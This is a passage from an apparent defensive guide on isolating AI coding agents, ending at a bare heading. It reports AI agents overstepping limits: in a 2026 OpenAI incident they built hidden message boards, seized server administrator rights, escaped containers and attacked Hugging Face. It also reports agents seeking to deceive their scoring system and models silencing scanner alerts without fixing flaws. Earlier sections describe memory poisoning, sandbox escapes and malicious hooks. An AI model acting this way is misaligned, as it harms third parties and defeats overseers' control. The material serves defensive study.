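The differences come partly from how each system handles text. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from a session, which may drop the instruction. Graphiti keeps the full record but retrieves short facts about how things are related, and in one run the researchers inspected, those facts didn't include the instruction. An attacker can tailor the instruction to each memory system. When a second model did this, the share of series affected rose to between 30 and 71%.

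The attack was weaker when the memory already held around 50 sessions of harmless conversation and the tasks came from all four areas. Under these conditions, the agent carried out the instruction in no more than 5.3% of later tasks with any system, and never with Letta. A low rate per task can still add up over a long series. With Memora, 45.2% of the series were affected at least once.

Deleting the original entry may not clean the memory, because after an agent follows a poisoned instruction, the memory system may save a record of that session that contains a second copy. In the tests with the original wording, 18 to 40% of the later tasks that retrieved the instruction got it at least partly from such copies. Restoring a backup from before the first exposure is safer than searching for bad entries, although it loses any useful information the agent has saved since.

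*MemoryDojo* didn't use programming tasks, so its rates may not carry over to coding agents. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) included code among the documents they used to plant false memories about the user. GPT-5.5 stored these memories in up to 99.8% of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, storing 15 in a set of 200 cases aimed at the agent's actions. Because models differ this much, an operator should repeat the test after changing models.

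*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that attacks succeed more often against agents that read and write memory more aggressively. The simplest precaution is therefore to turn memory off for runs that don't need it, and to stop other runs from saving memories once they have read untrusted material.

### Files that run after they leave the sandbox

Once a file leaves the sandbox, another program may run it with all the developer's permissions. Code editors do this routinely. When a developer opens a project, an editor may look for a Python interpreter, scan the Git settings and start the project's tasks, and each of these steps can run code from the project folder.

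In July 2026, the security firm Pillar published *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), seven case studies of sandbox failures in the coding tools Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In four cases, the agent wrote a file that the sandbox permitted, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it. In one of these, an editor extension ran a Python interpreter that the agent had altered. The other three cases involved a sandbox that permitted everything it didn't explicitly block, a list that approved "safe" commands regardless of their arguments, and a powerful local service that the agent could contact.

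Five of the seven flaws have been fixed. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but lowered their priority because it considered them hard to exploit. Pillar sells a product that monitors these handovers between agents and other programs, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the vendors' fixes support its findings.

If the sandbox shares a project folder with the host, a program on the host may run a new file moments after the agent writes it. A reset often comes too late to prevent this. Developers can reduce the risk by opening agent-edited projects in a sandboxed editor and turning off tasks that start automatically.

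### Configuration and instruction files

*Scanning the Harness* (2026) lists several parts of an agent's configuration besides settings: skills, commands, hooks, sub-agent descriptions, MCP server declarations, and instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. The model may ignore an instruction file, but the harness always runs a hook.

Attackers already use these files. The Mini Shai-Hulud malware campaign behind the TanStack attack compromised about 323 npm packages in May 2026. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the malware added start-up commands to the project settings of Claude Code and the editor VS Code. These commands stole credentials again whenever someone started a session or opened the folder, and copied themselves into other repositories on the machine. Clearing the agent's conversation history would not have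 removed them.

NVIDIA says agents must never modify configuration files, including those inside the project folder. The user shouldn't be able to approve such a change, and has to edit the file by hand. One reason is that hooks and the start-up commands for MCP servers often run outside the sandbox. Another is that a poisoned hook in a Git repository can affect everyone who clones it. NVIDIA also warns against saving approvals for later use, because an attacker could exploit a permission the user gave earlier for a legitimate change.

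Cohen and colleagues are less strict and would let an agent change such files with explicit approval. NVIDIA's rule is safer, since people who see many approval requests tend to accept them without reading them. But it conflicts with tools in some products. Gemini CLI has one that adds memories to its instruction file, GEMINI.md, and Cline has one that creates rule files. Operators who follow NVIDIA's rule have to disable these tools or have the agent suggest text for a person to add.

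The operator also needs to protect files made for other products. Cline, for instance, reads rules written for Cursor and Windsurf as well as its own, so an agent that can't change Cline's rules could still influence Cline by changing one of the others. In a disposable sandbox, the operator can make all these files read-only and discard any new ones before exporting the project.

### YoloFS

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) propose YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It is named after "YOLO mode", in which an agent acts without asking permission.

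The researchers first collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, covering 13 harnesses and just over two years. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness that hadn't yet caused harm. Among the incidents and attacks, 42% affected files or secrets outside the project. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Of the cases where the chance of recovery was known, 40% involved some permanent loss. These figures show what kinds of harm occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents cause it because people are more likely to report dramatic failures.

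YoloFS sits between the agent and the real files. Like an overlay, it stores changed files separately and leaves the originals intact. After each command, it takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed, so the agent can roll back if it sees something wrong. The agent can't commit its changes to the real file system. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits or discards them.

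Once a program has read a secret, nobody can undo it, so YoloFS controls access to sensitive files in advance. When a program tries to read an SSH key, for example, the user sees the file's path and can refuse. This is more informative than a request to approve a build command, which doesn't reveal that a dependency will look for the key.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command also caused hidden damage. In one, a tool for checking code style deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the remaining three because they looked like a normal part of the task, but the user could still reject them before they reached the real files.

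On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 98% of the time without YoloFS and 99% with it, and its average number of requests to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex without YoloFS succeeded 100% of the time and also averaged 0.4 requests.

The damage tests were fairly easy because the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and deleted or overwritten files stand out in a short list of changes. An attacker would try to make a change look as ordinary as the three Claude Code accepted. In a large project, the user would also have far more to review.

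The main benefit of YoloFS for surviving state is that a new start-up command or a changed shell setting appears in the list before it takes effect. A code editor running outside YoloFS still sees the original project, so it can't automatically run a file that the user hasn't committed. That protection ends when the user commits the file. YoloFS doesn't hold back network requests or changes to outside services.

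### Testing with harmless markers

A written inventory of what survives a reset may miss a recently added cache. The operator can check the inventory by leaving harmless markers in one run and looking for them in the next.

1. List every place a run can write. Search for writable folders from inside the sandbox, using the agent's own user account. Then add caches, package mirrors, memory stores, mounted folders and any outside service that the agent's credentials can reach.
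2. Put a different random string in each place and keep the list outside the sandbox. If a string turns up later, it will identify the channel. Leave a harmless background program running as well, to check that the reset stops it.
3. Add a control marker somewhere that should survive, such as a test branch in the repository. If the later search doesn't find it, the search itself is faulty.
4. Reset the environment in the same way as in normal use. A special clean-up for the test would hide the problem.
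5. Search from a new run for the same user. Repeat the search as a different user, in a different project and in a job with more rights, such as a test copy of the release job.
6. For each marker that survived, record who could write it and who could read it. Close the channel if nobody needs it. Otherwise restrict it, then run the test again.

Memory needs a different kind of marker because the system may reword what it stores. The tester can have the agent remember an invented preference, such as a favourite name for test files, and then give it a task where that preference would matter. It also helps to read the stored entries directly because, as the Graphiti results showed, a memory can contain text that one query doesn't retrieve but another might.

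One clean result is weak evidence that the platform doesn't reuse warm instances, because it may reuse them only occasionally. If a fraction p of new runs land on a used instance, the chance that n independent runs all land on fresh ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of detecting reuse that affects 5% of runs, and 299 for reuse that affects 1%. Tests at a quiet time of day may also give different results from tests under normal load.

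To check for the problem described in Pillar's case studies, the tester can turn on file-access logging on the host and open an exported test project in the usual editor. The log will show which programs read the marked files, and the tester can then find out whether any of those programs also run what they read.

In a column for SC Media, Pillar's chief executive, Ziv Karliner, recommends repeating security tests whenever models, tools, integrations or permissions change significantly. The marker test is also worth repeating after adopting a new base image, mount, cache setting or package mirror. Most of its steps are easy to automate, so operators can also run it on a schedule.

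The test covers only the places on the tester's list. To look for others, the operator can ask an agent in an isolated test copy of the system to leave a harmless message for its next run by any permitted means. The operator then resets the environment and checks whether a new agent can find the message.

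## How agents at OpenAI kept notes across disposable containers in 2026

Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI exchanged messages through a shared package server, although each agent worked in its own disposable container. Hundreds of them used such messages to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face. The incident is a useful test of disposable environments because OpenAI also rebuilt the server partway through. This erased the messages, but the agents had a new message board less than three days later. In this section, a run is one agent's attempt at one training or evaluation task.

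### The server that connected the containers

OpenAI gave each run a fresh container with tools such as a shell, Python and a package installer. The containers installed packages through an internal mirror that OpenAI ran on Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog.

Many runs used the same Artifactory credential. OpenAI calls it a "reader" credential in its timeline, but agents could write files with it, and they built the first message board without exploiting any flaw. The containers were separate, but the other agents could read anything an agent wrote to the Artifactory server.

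### From the first note to the rebuild

The earliest agent file OpenAI has found on the server dates from April 20. On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that required Google Drive files it couldn't access. It tried to reach the internet through the server, failed, and accidentally left a file there.

The first deliberate note came on May 12. An agent needed a protein database file it couldn't download, and reasoned that an agent in another environment might have it. It wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the server found notes like this one and began adding their own.

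By May 26, information on the board had helped agents find a flaw that let them reach the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access. The board stayed in use for another month.

On June 26, agents exploited a privilege-escalation flaw and became administrators of the server. They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They created persistent accounts and installed plugins that let them run commands on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and its improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

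The agents' traffic crashed the server late on July 4. Responders then found a persistent account, unauthorised repositories and the plugins. OpenAI took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on July 6 it brought a new server online with an empty cache. It also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the types of request agents could make.

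### How the board came back

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main board.

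OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. By 17:00 UTC on July 8, about 20 hours after the earliest run in the investigators' data, agents were exchanging messages through the new server. The main board started at about 23:00, when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Agents had written their earlier notes in files, but now they put messages in directory names. They could create these directories with the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

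OpenAI dates the new board to 16:01 that day. The difference is probably a matter of definition, since the agent that started the main board created test directories for about seven hours before using one for a message.

Within three hours of the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the evaluations had taken part, and they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some details of this account may be wrong, because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. That model made mistakes in the analysis and was also one of the two models involved in the incident. The other, an unreleased research model, accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack.

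Impossible tasks were a large part of the motive. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to deceive the scoring system. They believed that it would check how they had reached their answers, so they also looked for details of how it worked.

On July 9, an agent broke out of its container into the surrounding virtual machine. OpenAI's network controls blocked its first attempt to reach the internet, but it then got through by exploiting Artifactory. The next day, another agent found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

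About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until July 20.

### What discarding the containers achieved

Discarding a container removed what was inside it. Some containers reset in the middle of a run, which returned the agent to an earlier state and erased its recent memory. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents lost 3 to 4% of their activity this way after they had found the board. One agent later saw its own messages on the board and didn't remember sending them. Agents started saving backups of their notes on the board because a reset could erase the copies in their containers.

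The group weakened early on July 12, when many runs stopped at the same time for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. By then, all eleven agents the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped, and activity on the board fell sharply. The remaining agents still had the credentials and tools that others had posted, and the attack continued until Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

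The board also let one run continue another's work. About ten hours after the board started, a new agent introduced itself to the board's founder. The new agent had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so the founder sent it a file of its own findings. The new agent later coordinated hundreds of others. The file would have survived even if the founder's container had been discarded at that point.

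Some of the surviving state was outside OpenAI. Agents stored stolen credentials and payloads in someone else's account at another hosting company and shared files through Hugging Face datasets. Rebuilding OpenAI's server again would have left those copies in place.

The clearest case of persistence came on July 19, when agents running a different research model found key material and code that earlier runs had left in the server's cache and used them to make themselves administrators again. Anyone with the keys could issue new administrator credentials, so the earlier agents didn't need to leave any malware running. During the clean-up on July 20, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

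On July 9, agents replaced a trusted container image in the server's cache with their own version, so even a new container started from that image would have run their code immediately. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run had used the replacement.

Containers also kept running after agents had finished their work. Some agents left scripts behind to report on the scoring program after they had submitted their answers, and a few of these scripts sent messages to the board. An operator can prevent such messages by cutting a container's network access as soon as the agent finishes, before scoring begins.

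### Whether training preserved the habit

State can also survive in a model's weights. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns rewards, and the research model's training overlapped with the first message board. If using the board helped agents earn rewards, later versions of the model would be more likely to look for a similar channel, even after the server was rebuilt.

OpenAI thinks training probably contributed. It reviewed models' reasoning from training and found rare cases of agents communicating through improvised channels. It reports that training then reinforced this behaviour. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure also became more common.

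OODA Loop's *What Happened* makes the stronger charge that models in training used a message board to share ways of hacking and cheating and "were trained on that basis". OpenAI's account partly supports this but doesn't show how much reward agents earned by using the board.

The transcripts contain some evidence that the agents did not specifically remember the old board. The agent that started the main July board didn't know that others had started one a few hours earlier. It first discovered that it could create directories, then noticed that other agents were using the same server, and only then thought of leaving a message. Two agents also separately invented personal mailboxes on the board, about five hours apart. Agents with the same abilities, the same server and the same kind of impossible task may arrive at the same idea independently, and only one of the tens of thousands running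 had to do so.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that this behaviour became more serious during training, but only weak evidence that the first board caused it. OpenAI's explanation is that the behaviour generalised from training with an official tool for collaboration between agents, which could have happened even if nobody had ever written to Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues didn't study how the behaviour arose in training.

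A better test would compare versions of the model saved before and after the first message board appeared, running both in identical clean environments and measuring how often each creates a board. A third version, trained for as long as the later one but without access to any board, would help separate the board's effect from that of further training.

The possibility is serious enough to affect how a company responds to an incident. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Most operators don't train their own models, but those who fine-tune one on records of past agent runs should exclude runs in which agents broke the rules and keep an earlier version of the model to return to.

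### OpenAI's changes compared with the events

On July 20, OpenAI blocked its research containers from using Artifactory and later removed the server from that environment. This was the most relevant change because both the message boards and the July 9 route to the internet depended on Artifactory.

OpenAI also began to require a microVM for every run in the same environment, but this would have made less difference. Agents wrote to both boards from inside their containers, using access that OpenAI had given them, and the agent that broke out on July 9 was still inside a virtual machine when it reached the internet through the server.

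The supporting services also needed isolation. On July 19, agents used a known kernel flaw to escape from one of Artifactory's own containers to the host machine. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, calls the July rebuild a band-aid, partly because OpenAI hadn't patched this weeks-old flaw.

In August, OpenAI dealt with shared services more broadly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced standing privileges, and designed its network controls so that compromising one supporting service wouldn't by itself open a route to the internet. Many workloads stayed paused until they met the new requirements. These changes were a good response to the events, since Artifactory had been a single point of failure.

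In September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

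According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and cuts whole clusters off from the internet. This would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face if the barrier had held, but it would not have prevented the message board, which needed only an internal server.

The company therefore also has its strongest models try to communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that these tests found communication across isolated tasks, escapes from hardened virtual machines, and new paths to the internet. Removing Artifactory evidently wasn't enough to isolate the runs from one another.

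Better monitoring would have helped in July. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity, its new monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran this test, and the system may do worse on an unfamiliar kind of incident.

In May and June, the main problem was how people responded, since OpenAI staff had already seen the board. A more important change is therefore the rule that responders should pause an activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Following this rule on June 27 would probably have stopped the evaluation before agents first ran commands through their plugins on June 29.

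In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a model's output for a particular job within 35 seconds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's process may keep running. Control Room would have stopped agents from writing new messages, but responders would still have had to stop any background scripts and clear the server.

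### Which simpler measures would have worked

| Step | Simpler measure | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in files, from May 12 | A mirror that agents can only read | Prevents the notes |
| Administrator access, June 26 | A separate credential for each run | Little, unless it also has narrower rights |
| Messages in directory names, from July 8 | A read-only mirror that a separate job fills in advance | Prevents the messages |
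| Internet access through the server, July 9 | A mirror with no route to the internet | Closes this route |
| Replaced container image, July 9 | Specifying images by digest | Stops new containers from using the replacement |
| Old keys reused, July 19 | Frequent server rebuilds with new keys | Makes the stolen keys useless after the next rebuild |

A read-only mirror would have blocked the most important step, but only if agents had no way to change it. In July, some agents left messages by requesting web pages with invented names, which the server then stored in its cache. A mirror that fetches missing packages on request can have the same weakness, even if agents cannot upload to it. It is safer to have a separate job fill the mirror with approved packages, but an agent that needs a new package then has to wait for someone to add it.

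Giving each run its own credential would mainly have helped the investigation, because responders could have seen which run had written each note and revoked that run's access without affecting the others. It would have done less to prevent the incidents. The June attack started from the shared credential, but a separate one with the same rights would probably have worked too. When the board returned in July, OpenAI had already removed the shared credential.

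Regular rebuilds would have limited what agents could accumulate. Agents stole the server's signing key on July 13, and it was reused on July 19. A daily rebuild would have replaced the key before then, but a weekly one might have come too late. Neither schedule would have prevented agents from coordinating, since more than 50 of them were using the July board within three hours of its first message.

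## Scanning code with rules before it runs

A rule-based scanner checks code against fixed rules before the code runs and blocks any code that breaks them. Scanning this way is usually fast and gives the same result every time, but a rule catches only what its author thought to describe. In this section, a run is one execution of a script or command.

### One script under five checks

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a backup tool, and the agent writes this Python script:

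```python
import json
import subprocess
import requests

settings = json.load(open("settings.json"))
subprocess.run("tar czf backup.tgz " + settings["folder"], shell=True)
requests.post(settings["address"], data=open("backup.tgz", "rb"))
```

A script might read a folder name and a web address from a settings file, compress the folder and upload it to that address. The script is harmless if the settings name the project's documents folder and the company's own server. But if a malicious pull request has changed the address, the same script sends the folder to an attacker.

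The simplest check searches the text for patterns such as `rm -rf` or `shell=True`. Here it finds `shell=True`, which passes the command to a shell that would also execute any extra command someone had put in the folder name. A text search takes almost no time and works in any language. However, it also flags a comment warning against `shell=True`, and it can miss the same call written slightly differently. Denylists of shell commands often work this way, which helps explain why ShellSieve found most of them fragile.

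A syntax-tree check first parses the code into a tree in which each import, function call and argument is a separate node, so comments and spacing no longer matter. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bandit, a scanner for Python, runs its checks on this tree, while Semgrep uses rules that resemble the code they match. In the backup script, such a rule can find a call to `subprocess.run` that has the shell option on and a command built from a variable. The call is a weakness if other people can edit the settings, but the warning is a false alarm if only the developer can.

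An allowlist check can use the same tree, but it permits only listed imports and calls. If `json` is on the list and `subprocess` and `requests` are not, the check blocks the script. The author of the list doesn't have to anticipate every dangerous function. But coding agents constantly need to start programs and contact servers, and once the operator permits both modules, the check lets the script through.

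Data-flow tracking (also called taint analysis) follows values through a program from sources, where untrusted data comes in, to sinks, where it could do harm. CodeQL, for example, stores the program in a database and searches it for paths from sources to sinks. If the settings file counts as a source, a data-flow tool reports that the folder name reaches the shell and that the address decides where the upload goes. This is the most informative of the five results because it shows a reviewer that the script's safety depends on the settings. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) uses three agent tools that share a command-execution operation to make the same point, that the operation alone doesn't determine whether a tool is safe.

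Data-flow tracking depends on its lists of sources and sinks. If nobody has listed the settings file, the tool reports nothing. Data-flow tracking is also slower, so it is probably better suited to a check before merging than to one before each command. Lunghi and colleagues ruled out CodeQL for their experiments because they needed a result after every line of code.

A dependency check examines the packages the script loads but not what the script does. It compares the name, version and download source of `requests` with an approved list or a public registry. Bagmar and Saraf tested this kind of check, which can catch a misspelt or invented package name. Here it finds nothing wrong, because `requests` is a well-known package.

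None of the five checks inspects the address in the settings file, so each gives the same result for the harmless and harmful versions. To prevent the theft, the operator has to control who can change the settings or restrict which addresses the script can reach.

### Interpreters that execute only permitted code

Code that passes a scan normally runs in an ordinary interpreter, where it can use the whole language. A restricted interpreter instead enforces its rules during execution. It supports only part of the language and stops when it reaches an unsupported feature.

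An older tool, RestrictedPython, compiles a permitted subset of Python, but its documentation says it "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment". Its design notes explain that restricting the compiler isn't enough by itself because the compiled program can still call libraries.

The interpreter in smolagents, Hugging Face's agent library, goes through the code's syntax tree and executes one operation at a time. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, it blocks any import the user hasn't authorised and limits the total number of operations to stop endless loops. It would reject the backup script at the first line, since even `json` isn't on the default list of authorised imports.

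Hugging Face calls this interpreter "certainly not watertight" and advises that model-written code is safe to run only when isolated from the local machine. Some harmless-looking packages give access to dangerous ones, and even a permitted image library could fill the disk with files. But Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, a reference page for a later version, describes the same interpreter as "suitable for running untrusted code". The earlier warning is better supported, because NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* records that attackers could use permitted modules in version 1.14.0 to execute code outside the restrictions.

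The import list also tends to grow, because users add packages whenever an agent needs them. *Autonomous AI Agents*, by the security firm NCC Group, recommends against this. It suggests giving an agent a separate tool with built-in limits if it needs a database or the internet.

Pydantic, a software company, wrote its Monty interpreter from scratch, so there is no ordinary Python interpreter underneath to restrict. By default, code in Monty can't read files, open network connections or start programs, because the interpreter has no operations for these. The backup script therefore can't run. The operator could supply a backup function that accepts only certain folders and always uploads to the same server. But this function would run with the operator's full permissions, and Pydantic's *Security Model* warns that Monty can't guarantee such functions are safe.

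Monty's main attraction is speed. Pydantic gives its start-up time as 0.004 milliseconds, compared with 195 milliseconds for a Docker container. Its security is less certain. In 2026 the company offered $5,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from it, and *Hack Monty* (Hewitt, 2026) reports that someone succeeded in less than 48 hours. The cause was a memory error in the interpreter, not a flaw in the list of permitted operations, and the company has since patched it. Pydantic's page for a later release, *monty 0.0.21*, still describes the project as experimental and "not ready for prime time".

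Monty reuses each worker process for up to 1,000 sessions by default, so a compromised worker could read data from later sessions. Pydantic recommends setting this limit to one when users don't trust each other.

Restricted interpreters work well for calculations and for calling prepared tools, but poorly for ordinary software development, which needs test programs, package managers and third-party libraries. Even where they work well, the operator should run them inside a disposable sandbox, because both smolagents and Monty have had escapes.

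### CodeShield

Meta built CodeShield to scan code written by language models. The company first released it with its Llama 3 models and now includes it in LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of safeguards for agents. According to its documentation page, CodeShield combines text patterns with Semgrep rules, supports eight programming languages and covers more than 50 types of weakness.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes two tiers of code scanning. The first uses lightweight pattern matching and static analysis, and takes about 60 milliseconds. If it flags a possible problem, the code goes to a more thorough second tier, which takes around 300 milliseconds. In Meta's use, the first tier is enough for about 90% of inputs, which typically take under 70 milliseconds. The other 10% can take more than 300. The average is therefore roughly 60 + 0.1 × 300 =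 90 milliseconds.

This arrangement keeps the scanner fast, but the second tier never examines code that the first has passed. It can therefore correct false alarms but can't catch weaknesses that the first tier missed.

To measure accuracy, Chennabasappa and colleagues labelled 50 model-written pieces of code by hand in each of several languages. Of CodeShield's alerts, 96% were correct (its precision), and it caught 79% of the insecure pieces of code (its recall). With only 50 examples per language, the figures for individual languages are less reliable than the total. The researchers add that CodeShield isn't comprehensive and may miss weaknesses that depend on context.

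These figures measure insecure code, not malicious payloads. Language models had written the test code badly, and no attacker had tried to hide anything in it. A program that steals a key may contain no insecure pattern, because it can read a file and send a web request in the normal way. Meta's documentation states that CodeShield, together with other scanners, will identify malicious code before it runs. Chennabasappa and colleagues report no test of this and list malicious code execution among the threats they plan to cover later.

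### How well alerts match real weaknesses

Lunghi and colleagues obtained much less encouraging results with Semgrep and Bandit. They had three language models write Python programs for three benchmarks, and they judged security without relying on either scanner. They used real exploits against the running application for BaxBench, security tests for SecEvalPlus, and a language model as judge for RiskyPy. RiskyPy's tasks were chosen because scanners flag their solutions.

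The table shows the results for the strongest of the three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. It includes only programs that worked, and the last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Benchmark | Working programs | Share that were insecure | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 166 | 41.0% | 32.4% | 36% |
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 62.0% | 4.2% | 2% |
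| RiskyPy | 211 | 45.5% | 93.8% | 86% |

A useful scanner flags insecure programs much more often than secure ones. On BaxBench, the scanners flagged secure programs slightly more often than insecure ones. On RiskyPy, they caught nearly all the insecure programs, but only because they flagged almost everything. On SecEvalPlus, they flagged very little, catching at most 5.6% of any model's insecure programs. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that the alerts are only weakly informative.

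These results differ from CodeShield's mainly because they define insecure code differently. The people who labelled CodeShield's test set looked for insecure coding patterns, which are what its rules describe. BaxBench and SecEvalPlus test whether a program fails under attack. A risky-looking call may be impossible to exploit, while a missing permission check can be serious and leave no pattern for a rule to match.

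The choice of tasks also affects the results. BaxBench requires every server to accept connections from outside its container, and a Semgrep rule flags exactly that setting, so the most common alert on this benchmark is a false alarm. Lunghi and colleagues also didn't test CodeShield itself. They used a general Semgrep rule set, which has different rules, without adapting it.

RiskyPy and BaxBench may also mislabel some programs. On a sample of 50 programs, the RiskyPy judge agreed with one human expert on 74% and with another on 72%, while the two experts agreed with each other on only 66%. Errors in these labels would make any scanner look less informative than it is. BaxBench may count a program as secure because the benchmark's exploits missed a flaw. Still, for an operator who wants to know whether a program is safe, these tests are more useful than agreement with a list of patterns.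 CodeShield's 79% recall is better read as a measure of how well it finds the patterns it was built to find.

### When the agent sees the alert

Chennabasappa and colleagues describe an agent that copies an unsafe database query from a popular web page. CodeShield rejects the change, and the agent rewrites the query until it passes.

Lunghi and colleagues tested a faster version of this loop. Their harness ran Semgrep after each line, removed any flagged code and gave the model the alert before it continued. Their "Steering" method puts the alert in the user's message, along with advice on how to fix the problem. On RiskyPy, this raised DeepSeek's share of programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. When the model instead criticised its own work without a scanner, the share was 63.5%. Steering therefore did only slightly better than self-criticism, but it cost less because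 it used 1.7 times the output of unaided generation, compared with 18.3 times for self-criticism.

On BaxBench, the same method reduced the share from 38.9% to 28.6%. In 79 of 83 cases, the models removed the network setting that the task required, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. Human developers tend to ignore false alarms, but these models acted on them and broke working programs.

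A model can also remove an alert without removing the weakness. Across the three models and four scanner-guided methods on RiskyPy, the share of working programs with no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that were working and secure rose significantly in only two. An operator who judges a retry loop by how many programs eventually pass the scanner will therefore overestimate its benefit.

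The best results came from rules with a simple local fix, such as replacing one XML parser with a safer one. The YUL hook described earlier has the same advantage, because the agent only has to change a version number. For other rules, it is sensible to limit retries, keep the first alert in the log and then ask a person. Operators should also turn off rules that conflict with the task. All three models in these tests were small or medium-sized and worked without an agent harness, so leading agents may handle alerts better.

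### Checking whether a command is valid

Some mistakes are much easier to detect. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests a verifier for shell commands that checks whether the shell can parse the command, whether the program exists on the machine, and whether the program's help text lists the options used.

The test set had 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid examples written by people, and the rest contained a deliberate error. The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The median check took 2.55 milliseconds.

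All 198 false alarms came from options that the verifier did not find in the help text. The checks on syntax and program names produced no false alarms and caught half of the errors, although that proportion reflects how Althoubi built the test set. Skipping one ambiguous type of option reduced the false-positive rate to 7.0% without lowering recall. Althoubi recommends blocking only commands that fail the syntax or program-name check, and warning the agent about doubtful options.

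The verifier checks only whether a command is valid, so a correctly written command that deletes the whole project passes all three checks. Althoubi assumes that the agent makes honest mistakes, and relies on a sandbox to handle malicious behaviour. The verifier is worth having because it adds little overhead and prevents wasted steps, but its 95.8% figure shouldn't be used to estimate how many attacks a system will stop.

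### Few tests of agent-written code

Only one of the 39 execution-security papers in Rashidi's survey, SecureVibeBench, is about static analysis of agent-generated code. It uses the analysis to grade finished code, not to block code before it runs. CodeShield and the experiments by Lunghi and colleagues come closer, but they cover single pieces of code from a model, not the hundreds of commands and edits in an agent's task.

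Much of the related work scans the software that agents run on. *Agent Audit* (2026) analyses the Python code and configuration of agent applications, using a benchmark of 42 known vulnerabilities. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found that existing tools caught only 14 to 25% of the flaws in its benchmark of agent software. Those tools' rules mainly cover web and other conventional applications, which lack parts such as skill loaders and memory writers. A scanner that does well on conventional code may do as badly as these tools did when it scans code written by agents.

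Other researchers scan third-party skills, and *AgentTrap* (2026) provides the nearest measurement for malicious payloads. The strongest outside scanner flagged 50 of 91 malicious test cases (55%). VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus programs, flagged none, because antivirus signatures depend on features of known malware. These rates may not apply to scripts that an agent writes during a task, because skills are partly ordinary language and *SkillsMetric* (Zhang, 2026) classes only eight of 16 types of attack on them as code-level.

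Operators can get more relevant figures by labeling a sample of commands and scripts from their own logs, adding harmless test versions of the attacks they worry about, and measuring how many of each the scanner flags.

### The gap between check and use

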